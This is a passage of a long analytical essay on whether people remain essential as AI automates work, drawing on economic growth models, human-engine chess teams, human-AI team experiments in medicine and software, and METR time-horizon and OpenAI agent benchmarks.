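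Aghion and colleagues also found that, with an elasticity below 1, growth can explode only if machines take over every task. If the elasticity is exactly 1, a large enough fraction of tasks is enough. Even complete automation might not cause an explosion, because ideas may get harder to find and some things are hard for any intelligence to improve. Computers became about 10¹¹ times faster between 1943 and 2016, but power stations improved only modestly, and the laws of thermodynamics limit their efficiency. These obstacles would slow growth, but they would not leave any of the work to people.

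Jones and Tonetti calibrated the model with American historical data. To estimate the fraction of tasks machines had taken over in each decade, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge which were automated. In private business as a whole, the fraction rose from 33 per cent in 1950 to 55 per cent in 1975, 72 per cent in 2000 and 81 per cent in 2023. They estimated that machines' productivity at their tasks had grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. If machines had improved just as quickly but taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 per cent of the productivity growth since then would have been lost.

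They rightly called their measurement "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. But the general point, that improving existing machines brings little benefit once other tasks become the bottleneck, probably doesn't depend on the exact figures.

Jones and Tonetti also worked out what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks now account for a fraction s of all costs, output grows by a factor of

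(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

With an elasticity of 0.5, this is 1/(1 − s), which is Amdahl's limit with costs in place of hours. Software makes up about 2 per cent of American output, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2 per cent. Jones and Tonetti then supposed that mental work people could do remotely on a computer accounts for a third of output. With their preferred elasticity of 0.3, infinite productivity in all such work would raise total output by less than a fifth. With an elasticity of 0.5, output would rise by half, and with 0.75 it would more than triple. The estimates they cite, which range from about 0.3 to 0.7, are for the elasticity between capital and labour, and they treat them as upper limits on the elasticity between tasks.

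In this example, computers have taken over all the mental work and step 5 has come true, but the economy is hardly any larger. Slow economic growth is therefore poor evidence that people still contribute to problem solving. Coey (2025) made a similar point about arguments from bottlenecks, noting that AI could transform broad sectors of the economy and greatly raise living standards while total growth stayed slow, because spending and labour would shift towards sectors that were not improving.

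The futures that Jones and Tonetti simulated have very different endings.

| Tasks machines never take over | Capital's share of income in the end | Growth in income per person |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Falls to zero | Slows to about 0.5% a year |
| A fraction that shrinks for ever but never reaches zero | Stays near 37% | Speeds up slowly |
| None after some date | Rises to 100% | Explodes |

In the first row, machines do 97 per cent of the tasks and eventually earn nothing, because their work has become almost free. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth follows indistinguishable paths in all three rows for about the next 75 years. The problem of the two curves therefore recurs in this model of a whole economy, and nobody could tell from the growth figures for 2050 or 2075 whether the last 3 per cent of tasks would ever be automated.

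Faster automation makes the difference appear sooner. If the whole economy behaved as the computer industry has, growth would exceed 6 per cent a year by 2030 and approach 10 per cent by 2040, and income would become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always needed people. Infinite income is a sign that the model has broken down, but it shows how much the projection depends on whether such tasks remain.

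Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to the paper, predicted growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, mainly because automation would come earlier. The fastest scenario in the version of the paper it discussed had 13 per cent. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thought that economists and AI researchers disagree largely because economists regard bottlenecks as serious constraints. The dispute is mostly about speed, and people who expect 10 per cent growth in 2040 may agree with people who expect 30 per cent about whether computers will eventually do everything.

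### The value of the last human step

Most of these models are about how much people and machines produce, but in many kinds of work quality matters more. A proof with one false step is invalid, however good the other steps are. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies work in which the quality of the result depends on the quality of each task multiplied together. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

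Suppose a job has ten steps, and the quality of the result is the product of the qualities of the steps, where 1 is perfect. A machine does nine of the steps with a quality of 0.9 each, which gives a product of 0.39. If a person raises the quality of the tenth step from 0.8 to 0.9, the result improves by 0.039. If better machines do the nine steps with a quality of 0.99 each, their product is 0.91, and the same human improvement adds 0.091, more than twice as much.

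The person may also do the step better. Gans and Goldfarb assumed that a worker has a fixed amount of time and spends it on whatever tasks the machines don't do, so someone who used to divide the day among ten tasks can spend all of it on one. For both reasons, workers' incomes can rise while machines take over most of a job. Gans and Goldfarb concluded that the usual forecasts, which average how exposed each task in a job is to automation, overstate how many people will lose their jobs.

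However, the same multiplication also gives employers a stronger reason to replace the person as the other steps improve. If a new machine could do the tenth step with a quality of 0.95 instead of the person's 0.9, the switch would add 0.019 to the result when the other steps were poor and 0.046 when they were good.

People may also lose steps that they do better than a computer. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, modelled work as a sequence of steps that AI can run in unbroken chains. If people are better only at step 5, a firm may still let AI do steps 1 to 10 in one run, because otherwise somebody has to read what it did in the first four steps, do the fifth, and explain the result to it before the sixth. They found that AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the neighbouring ones, which fits the model. In such work, people could lose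 the remaining steps suddenly, before computers became better at each of them.

*Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, gives another reason to expect a sudden change. People often do one task partly because it keeps them good at another. An accountant who no longer enters figures may be slower to notice one that looks wrong. Automating the first few tasks in such a group may add little or nothing to output, because people go on doing some of them for practice. Automating the rest adds more, because people no longer need the practice.

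Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that when AI does 90 per cent of a job, the remaining 10 per cent could expand to fill the day. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* points out that lawyers might instead have less to do, so clients would need fewer of them. If a lawyer can handle ten times as many cases, all the lawyers stay busy only if clients bring ten times as many. If lower prices only double the number of cases, a fifth of the lawyers can do the work. But the work still depends on people until computers can do the last tenth too.

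Leaving part of the work to people may sometimes be cheaper than automating all of it. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) treats automation as a choice of how accurate an AI to pay for, and the cheapest choice can be partial automation. If the last few per cent of accuracy costs more than a person's wages, a firm will keep the person. People could keep part of the work for a long time this way, but only while the extra accuracy costs more than they do, and the price of computing has been falling for decades.

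### If no essential step is closed

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, examines what happens if computers can eventually do every kind of work. He assumes that every kind of valuable work can be done with a finite amount of computing, however large, and that the total amount of computing grows without limit. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the knowledge of how to turn computing into every kind of work, including physical work, because he assumes computers can control the necessary machines.

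Restrepo distinguished bottleneck work from supplementary work. Bottleneck work has to expand, or become infinitely valuable, for the economy to keep growing. His examples include producing energy, advancing science and making decisions. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it. He said it might include crafts, hospitality, customer support, court judgments and academic economics.

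He proved that computers eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, although people may do some of it alongside them. People could not keep some of this work to themselves indefinitely by specialising in whatever they were relatively best at, as countries do when they trade. Suppose computers did half of the essential tasks and people did the other half. As computing grew, computers would do ever more of their half, while people's output stayed the same. The human tasks would become so valuable that it would eventually be worth using computers for them, even very inefficiently.

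After that, people and computers no longer need each other. If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

Y = A(Q + E)

where Q is the total amount of computing, A is a constant, and E is the amount of computing it would take to replace everything people do. The computer share of output is therefore Q/(Q + E). This has the same form as Kurzweil's C/(C + H), but in Restrepo's model it is legitimate to add human and computer work together only once computers can do every essential task.

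Restrepo cited estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that the economy might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Even at the higher figure for the brain, eight billion people would contribute less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total. The 10⁵⁴ figure is extremely speculative, but the conclusion depends only on Q becoming much larger than E.

People would still be worth paying, because their work would save some computing. If computing and human skill were the only scarce resources, total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. But wages would stop growing with the economy, and labour's share of income would fall towards zero. Restrepo noted that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but would hardly change if the same happened in his AGI world.

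Strictly speaking, the computer share approaches 100 per cent without reaching it, as in Kurzweil's formula. Some supplementary work may also stay entirely human, because the computing needed to replace it would cost more than the work is worth. Step 5 is then literally false, but this gives little reason to think that people would still be needed.

In Restrepo's account of the transition, people whose skill computers still lack can earn a large premium if computing is plentiful and the delay is in finding methods. The premium disappears at once when someone finds the method for the last task that uses their skill. Rising pay for the remaining human work is therefore consistent with both a lasting human role and one that is about to end.

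### The assumption that decides

These economists mostly agree on what each assumption implies. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, found that automating part of a complex task raises the demand for human work on the rest, so that scarce human work becomes a bottleneck. Automating the whole task removes the bottleneck. The crucial question is whether any essential step will remain that computers cannot do. Restrepo assumed that none will. Jones and Tonetti tried several answers, chosen to illustrate the possibilities and not because historical evidence favoured one of them.

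How easily people can be replaced in general matters less than whether any step is closed to computers. If a step is closed, a low elasticity of substitution lets the small amount of work left to people hold back everything else. If no step is closed, a low elasticity only delays full automation, and it increases the reward for automating the last steps.

Choosing what to work on is a common candidate for a closed step. Jones (2026) wrote in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers can invert matrices (a standard calculation) very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert. This is true of a program that only inverts matrices. A computer that has to design a bridge decides which matrices to invert, and people decide whether to build the bridge. Each time people hand over a larger problem, the computer takes over some of the decisions they used to make. An argument for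 a closed step must therefore identify a decision that people cannot hand over as part of a larger problem.

People may also keep work in which others want a person, such as therapy. Restrepo replied that enough computing could make up for the missing human touch. He imagined a system as good as the world's best doctors and asked whether parents would keep a sick child from it. Perhaps they would not, but some would still want a person to tell them the diagnosis. A law could also require a human judge to sign every verdict. Such preferences and laws might keep people in work indefinitely, but they would not show that computers needed people to find the right diagnosis or verdict.

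The answer also depends on which tasks are counted. Jones and Tonetti thought people would probably keep helping patients with dementia through confused nights, rewiring old buildings and running kindergartens for several decades. These are reasonable examples for a model of the whole economy, but much of their difficulty is physical or social. Someone could accept them all and still believe that computers will eventually do all the work of proving theorems or designing drugs. An argument that people will keep a part in problem solving has to identify a step in solving the problem itself that computers can't take over.

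## Whether people still add anything when the computer is stronger

Many experiments on people and computers never test the computer alone, so they cannot measure how much the person adds. That measurement matters most when the computer is stronger, because the person must then add something despite being worse at the task overall.

Chess has the longest record. Programs clearly overtook the best players around 2005, and people have competed with programs at their side since 1998.

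### Teams against machines

In June 1998, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a form of chess he called Advanced Chess, in which each player could consult a chess program, or engine, on a PC during the game. Kasparov (2010) recalled in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. With computers they drew 3–3. Kasparov had been better at calculating tactics, but now the engines did that for both of them. The match is good evidence that computers can reduce the difference in strength between two players. It is no evidence about whether the players added anything to the engines, because neither man played against an engine working alone.

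The freestyle tournaments on the Playchess server provided that comparison. There were eight between 2005 and 2008, with $132,000 in prizes according to Ozymandias (2019), a pseudonymous regular competitor. Anyone could play unaided, enter an engine to play by itself, or compete in a team of people and computers, which chess players call a centaur.

Unaided computers did badly in the first Freestyle chess tournament. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that both versions of the chess supercomputer Hydra, with 16 and 32 processors, were eliminated early. One unaided machine reached the last eight, where a grandmaster using a weaker machine completely outclassed it, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three computers.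 ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gave their ratings as 1685 and 1398, at least 800 points below a typical grandmaster's.

Kasparov concluded that process mattered more than strength. The amateurs were skilled at making their computers look deeply into the right positions, which was enough to beat both stronger players using computers and stronger computers playing alone. This is a fair reading of one tournament, though the amateurs' process was better partly because they had three computers.

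Later tournaments were less one-sided. A team running Hydra won the second, according to ChessBase's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*. In 2007 a 32-processor machine playing alone came first among 112 entrants in a qualifying stage, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). Even so, Shoresh and Loewenstein's *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) notes that teams consistently took the top places when the engines were already better than any person.

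Tournament results depend partly on luck, so the computer-chess researcher Kenneth Regan compared the moves instead. His *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used Stockfish 4, an engine from 2013, to judge 850 freestyle performances and about as many by computers playing alone in the same years. The freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often they matched Stockfish's top-rated move, but slightly fewer than half when they were ranked by the average size of their errors. The computers with the smallest errors came mostly from matches with more thinking time, so the teams may have played better than their places in the second ranking suggest.

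### The advantage shrinks

By 2013 some players suspected that people had stopped helping. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013), listed four ways in which a person could improve on an engine:

- steering its search away from unpromising lines
- noticing where different engines disagree and making them look more closely
- telling it when to hurry and when to think
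- preparing a trap for an opponent whose opening moves are known in advance

Cowen thought that better engines made all of these harder to exploit except the second. Even with the second, people had to look deeper to find a serious disagreement between engines, and had more trouble deciding which to trust once both were close to perfect. Older engines had recognisable flaws, such as handling blocked pawns poorly, so a person who knew those flaws could tell when to step in.

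The time available also mattered. Players on an engine forum thought that people could no longer improve on the engine's play in a ninety-minute game, but still could when they had a day for each move. Cowen expected people's contribution to shrink in the same way in other jobs. Someone might spend thirteen years correcting a program that reads medical scans, taking longer each year to find a mistake, until they no longer added anything.

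The most direct test came a few months later, in the Freestyle Battle of 2014. Its thirty entrants could play each game as a human–computer team or leave it to an engine, and each side had ninety minutes plus fifteen seconds per move. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) gives the results after 18 of the 29 rounds. In 96 games against unaided engines, the teams had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13, scoring 56 per cent of the points.

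In chess ratings, that is a lead of about 40 points, which may be too high. The teams had White, which has the advantage of moving first, in 54 of the games. With equal numbers of each colour, they would have scored about 54 per cent. If teams and engines had been equally good, a lead at least this large for either side would still have occurred about one time in ten. The organisers also did not equalise the hardware. In the 30 games against a privately owned engine on unusually powerful machines, the teams won four, lost four and drew the rest. Against all the other engines they scored 58 per cent. A team may have been making up for an engine's weak hardware as much as for its weak judgement.

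In the same year, the grandmaster Naroditsky tried to make up for a weaker engine. *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* describes how he played Stockfish 5, rated 3290, with help from a 2008 version of Rybka rated about 3050. An engine 240 points weaker should score about 20 per cent by itself, or slightly less than one point in four games. Naroditsky had expected the pair to be "tough to crack", but they lost the first two games. Two games are too few to prove much.

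By 2017 the best-informed players thought the advantage had almost gone. In *$20,000 ICUC*, a discussion of that year's largest freestyle tournament, Ozymandias still believed that a team played better than an engine, but called the gap between the top two teams and the best engines negligible. Another competitor wrote that most wins came from errors in the prepared openings or from playing one of the few weak entrants. With so many draws, a slip of the mouse or a lost connection could decide a player's final place. The Algorithmic Bridge calls the stage at which nobody can improve an AI's results "ultrahuman" and says that chess has reached it, which is probably right for games that last an hour or two.

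### Correspondence chess

People are most likely to help when they have plenty of time. In correspondence chess, a player may take days over a move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines.

In *Talking modern correspondence chess* (Nastasio, 2018), the American player Wolff Morrow explained how he worked. He would play out an engine's plan, study the resulting position, then go back and have the engine analyze moves it had left out. He kept notes on every type of move, and the move he finally chose was not always the one the engine rated highest. He was still using a computer from 2008, yet ranked ninth in the United States. If results depended only on the engine, someone with a ten-year-old machine should not have done so well. Morrow thought a player who only copied the engine could reach a fairly good rating but not the top.

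Morrow also doubted that AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's self-taught neural network, would reach the semi-final of a proper engine tournament. He misjudged the direction of chess, because within a few years the leading engines all used neural networks. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world correspondence championship in 2022, thought they had transformed correspondence chess.

In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) described how he used to win. In 2017 he beat the Russian correspondence champion with a new twelfth move, which he had thought of himself and then confirmed with a computer. Other people and engines had missed it because at first sight it seemed to lose a piece. In the world championship final he won only two of his sixteen games, one of them because his opponent made a clerical error. He put the most effort into a game against Sergey Osipov, which ended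 in a draw. In that game he manoeuvred for 37 moves to make Osipov advance one pawn by one square, a plan he believed, perhaps rightly, was beyond what engines could calculate.

The results of the finals fit his account. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship, in the 1960s, with twelve more wins than losses. The winner of the 24th had six wins and the winner of the 29th had three, according to ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final*. According to CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, 75 per cent of games were drawn in the 25th final and 93 per cent in the 30th.

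The share of draws fell to 87.5 per cent in Edwards's final, but only because one man lost 13 of his 16 games. Only four of the other 123 games had a winner. In the thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion*, a member of the US Chess forum checked a couple of the man's losses with Stockfish and found the final positions level, so the man probably stopped for reasons other than his position on the board. The 34th final began in December 2024. By the time of Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2026), players had finished 54 per cent of the games, all of them draws.

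The draws in the table don't show that people now add nothing. A draw is probably the correct result of chess, as it is of noughts and crosses, so once both sides play well enough, they draw whether the good moves come from a person, an engine or both. A person could be preventing a loss every few games and the table would look the same. The finals also have people on both sides, so even wins would only show that some teams are better than others.

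A proper test would set a team of human and engine against the same engine playing alone, with the same hardware and the same number of days for each move, and give each side White equally often. If the team won 3 per cent of the games, lost 2 per cent and drew the rest, it would take about 2,000 games to tell this small advantage apart from luck, and a correspondence game can last more than a year. Fewer games would be needed if they started from risky openings such as the King's Gambit, which one of the 2017 competitors suggested as a cure for draws.

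No such match has settled the question. People may still add something in very slow chess, but it would be surprising if they still added much. Edwards himself thought people's main remaining hope might be long manoeuvres behind fixed pawns.

### Choosing between two players

A weaker player could still be useful if it is sometimes right when the stronger one is wrong. Shoresh and Loewenstein measured how often this happens, using programs in place of people. Their team paired Maia, a program trained on human games to play like a strong human amateur rated 1900, with Leela, which had learned only by playing against itself. When both suggested the same move, the team played it. When they differed, a third program, the manager, chose between the two moves.

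The simulated team played 1,000 games against Stockfish under each kind of manager. A win counted as one point and a draw as half. In the first experiment Maia and Leela were about equally strong.

| Who chose the moves | Score |
|---|---|
| Leela alone | 35% |
| Maia alone | 40% |
| Team, managed by an expert engine on a shallow search | 48% |
| Team, managed by the expert engine at its best | 50% |
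| Team, managed by a network trained to choose between the two | 54% |
| Team, managed by an "oracle" | 80% |

The expert could have scored 94 per cent by playing for itself, but it added only ten points to Maia's score when limited to choosing between Maia's moves and Leela's. Shoresh and Loewenstein think the expert was too strong to choose well for them, because it rated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself, when Maia and Leela had to follow it up. The trained network did better, although it saw only the position and not the suggested moves. It learned which of the two players to rely on in each position.

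The oracle played out both moves against a full model of the opponent and chose the one that led to the better result. Shoresh and Loewenstein take its score as a sign of how much a human–machine team could gain. The estimate is generous, because anyone who can see how a game will end before choosing a move will gain from having a second move to choose from, even if the player who suggested it has no special insight. So the gap between 54 and 80 per cent reflects both the weaker player's real strengths and the benefit of foresight, which no real manager has.

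The experiments with unequal teams are closer to how people and computers compare today. When Leela was moderately stronger, the expert and the trained network both still improved on Leela alone. Neither did with the two strongest versions. The oracle still produced large gains, though it rarely chose Maia's move. The weaker player's useful moves seem to be important but rare, which makes them hard to spot.

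They also didn't follow a pattern that a person could easily learn. In the early 1980s, researchers had found that machines were better at tactics and people at positional play. Shoresh and Loewenstein tested fifteen simple features of the position, such as the number of pieces left and the freedom of the king, but none explained much about when the network preferred Maia. This supports Cowen's point that as engines lose their obvious flaws, people become less able to sense when to step in. However, the study used no real people, and a person who can discuss a plan with an engine over several days has more information and options than a manager who can only choose between two moves.

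### Experiments outside chess

The broadest evidence from real people is *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone. It covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. These experiments gave 370 comparisons, which Vaccaro and colleagues combined by expressing each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how far results spread around their average.

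| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat AI alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 |

The first row comfortably supports step 1 of the symbiosis argument. The last row shows that when the computer was stronger, adding a person clearly made results worse on average. When people were stronger, the team did better than either the people or the computer alone, so both contributed.

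In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In another, people identified birds from photographs. They were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI again 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI.

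The kind of task also mattered. On decision tasks, where people chose among fixed options, teams did worse than the better party alone, by 0.27. On tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, teams did better by an average of 0.19, but only about a tenth of the comparisons were of this kind, and the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The experiments are old, and most of the systems in them did one narrow job. An update with current models might give different averages for particular tasks. It would probably also include many more tasks in which the AI is stronger than people, the kind in which the losses occurred.

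Medicine has some of the best later trials, because several tested the AI alone on the same written cases as the doctors. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh and colleagues, 2024) gave 50 doctors up to six cases each and let half the doctors use GPT-4, then a leading model. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (McDuff and colleagues, 2025) used 302 difficult cases from a medical journal and counted how often the right diagnosis appeared in a list of ten. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2025) had 70 clinicians work with a version of GPT built to compare its opinion with theirs.

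| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | about 90% |
| McDuff and colleagues | 34% | 52% | 59% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |

The AI alone did best in every row, although in the last row the difference between it and the teams could have been chance. The middle row shows how the symbiosis argument can go wrong. AI raised the doctors' score by 18 points, and a hospital that looked only at this figure would conclude that the partnership was working well, even though the AI alone scored 7 points higher than the doctors using it.

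Everett and colleagues came closest to closing the gap, with a system that set out where the doctor and the AI agreed and disagreed. In a further trial, Goh and colleagues (2025) asked 92 doctors how they would manage a patient's care, which depends more on judgement and less on a single right answer. Doctors with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than doctors without it and about the same as GPT-4 alone, so the doctors added little or nothing to what GPT-4 achieved by itself.

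All these trials began with a case that somebody had already written up. In a clinic, a doctor has to examine the patient, notice what seems odd and decide what to ask, and the trials did not measure these skills. They are strong evidence that doctors added little to the reasoning of 2023 and 2024 models once the facts were on paper, but weak evidence about medicine as a whole.

Software development also has a well-known trial, but it compared programmers working with and without AI. In early 2025, METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks that 16 experienced programmers had chosen from their own projects. The programmers expected AI to save them about a quarter of their time. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with it, so even step 1 was false for these programmers and tools. Afterwards, the programmers still believed AI had made them faster.

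That result is now out of date. METR (2026) reported a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten who had also taken part in the first trial, AI cut task time by an estimated 18 per cent, with a plausible range from 38 per cent less time to 9 per cent more. For the 47 newcomers, it cut task time by an estimated 4 per cent, with a range from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

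METR considers even these figures unreliable, and probably too low, because people no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the programmers said they had held back tasks they did not want to risk doing without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which it was forbidden. Others ran several AI agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken. METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but has little evidence of how much. Neither trial tested the AI working alone, so they don't show whether the programmers improved on what it would have done by itself.

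### How people make a stronger computer worse

Naroditsky's two games show most of the ways a person can spoil a computer's work. In the first, he followed Rybka's top suggestion on move 15 and lost a pawn for nothing. He then lost faith in Rybka and rejected its advice on move 28, when it was right. In the second game, he held a level position for more than fifty moves, grew tired, and played the move that Rybka briefly ranked first without letting it finish its analysis. He also correctly overruled Rybka once, on move 16, but that was not enough to save the game.

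In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues showed professional radiologists an AI's predictions alongside chest X-rays. On average, the predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own opinions. When a prediction matched their opinion, they treated it as independent confirmation, although both were based on the same X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could unlearn these habits, it was best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to both.

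People can also fail to give the computer the information it needs. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) asked nearly 1,300 members of the British public to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios. Given the full text of the scenarios, the language models named a relevant condition 95 per cent of the time. People who talked to the same models did so less than 35 per cent of the time, no better than people who used their usual methods. Some left out important symptoms, and others did not take up the model's correct suggestion.

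Delay is a smaller problem in most work, but it can decide a chess game. Nickel noted that an engine playing alone keeps analysing during its opponent's turn and can reply at once, while a team loses minutes operating its computers and discussing what they show. In a 2014 game, a player moved after three and a half minutes and missed a winning attack because he trusted engines that rated the position as a draw. When testers left Stockfish running on an ordinary computer, it found the winning move in three minutes, but Houdini, another leading engine, took well over an hour.

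A person who could always tell whether they or the computer was right would avoid nearly all of this. Suppose a person is right in 80 of 100 cases and a computer in either 90 or 98. When they disagree and one of them is right, the person chooses which answer to use.

| Out of 100 cases | Computer right in 90 | Computer right in 98 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 75 | 79 |
| Only the computer right | 15 | 19 |
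| Only the person right | 5 | 1 |
| Neither right | 5 | 1 |
| Team, if the person always picks the right answer | 95 | 99 |
| Team, if the person picks the right answer 80% of the time | 91 | 95 |
| How often the person must pick correctly to match the computer | 75% | 95% |

If the person always chooses correctly, the team beats the computer in both columns, so a person who is much worse at the task than the computer can still improve the result. Brooks's inequality, IA > AI, is true to this extent. But with a person who chooses correctly 80 per cent of the time, the team gets one more right answer than the weaker computer alone and three fewer than the stronger one alone.

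Choosing well therefore matters more than being good at the task, as the amateurs of 2005 showed. Choosing is easy in some work, because a programmer can run the tests and a mathematician can put rival proofs through a proof checker. A team that does this never has to give up a right answer for a wrong one. But a computer can run the same tests and proof checker without human help. Even in chess, where moves can't be checked as clearly, the best practical manager in Shoresh and Loewenstein's first experiment was a neural network.

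A human decision-maker is harder to replace when they know something the computer doesn't. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists were more accurate when they could see the patient's clinical history, which the AI had not used. Radiologists can make this contribution only as long as the AI isn't given the history too.

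## How much of research and software work computers now do

In chess, the rules define the problem and the result shows who played better. People who do research or develop software often have to find out what the problem is, and may not know for months whether they have solved it. This open-ended work is the hardest case for the symbiosis argument. If computers can take over only the parts with clear instructions and a clear test, their share of the work could rise a long way and then stop.

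### The length of task a computer can finish

The best-known measure of progress in this kind of work is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI systems attempt the same tasks. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes in half of its attempts. The system itself may be faster, so one with a two-hour horizon might need only ten minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

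To find the horizon, METR fits a logistic curve to each system's successes and failures, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. In a simple form,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks. They estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate it would pass 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, in less than two years.

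A system with a 27-hour horizon still fails at some shorter tasks, and somebody has to find those failures. If k is 1, it completes 80 per cent of tasks that take a person 6.75 hours and 90 per cent of three-hour tasks, but it reaches 99 per cent only on tasks that take about 16 minutes.

The growth rate of the time horizon is more certain than its length. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times, which come from few attempts and sometimes from estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But an error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

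A more basic complaint is that the tasks are unlike real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quoted METR's own list of differences. A program scores every answer, so the tasks leave little room for judgement. None involves working or competing with anyone else, few require a system to be careful with a limited resource, and few carry a penalty for mistakes. Witkin concluded that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of office workers. This goes too far, because much programming comes with tests that a program can run. But the tasks do favour AI's strengths. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, where companies can train systems by trial and error because a computer can check the answers.

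### Work inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) measures how well coding agents did on real tasks that the company's researchers gave them. The agents completed an estimated 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks by themselves in March and 46 per cent in October. Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

METR's formula also gives a rough time horizon for this work. If a typical task takes three hours in the first group and six in the second, each month's two success rates determine h and k. The last two rows of the table come from this calculation.

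| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-to-four-hour tasks completed | 23% | 46% |
| Four-to-eight-hour tasks completed | 13% | 35% |
| Length of task completed half the time | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| Length of task completed 80% of the time | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The curve is fitted to only two points, and the bottom row lies well outside their range. Still, the calculation may explain why people who study the same company disagree about how fast AI is improving. The length of task that the agents complete half the time grew 2.6-fold in seven months, but the length they complete reliably hardly grew at all. Naam, who thinks the famous charts are wrong, uses the length of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time. He calculated about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, and found that benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times as long.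 His figure for OpenAI allows for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools.

Some of the gap arises because METR times people with general skill in the field, while an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times faster. Dividing the 27-hour horizon by ten gives 2.7 hours, close to the 2 hours 21 minutes in the table. At 80 per cent success, however, the gap is much larger than a factor of ten. Real work seems to contain many short tasks that still go wrong for reasons the benchmarks don't capture.

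OpenAI's success rates also vary widely by type of work. The figures below combine OpenAI's summary with breakdowns from two news reports, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some categories are broader than others.

| Kind of work | Completed by agents alone |
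|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
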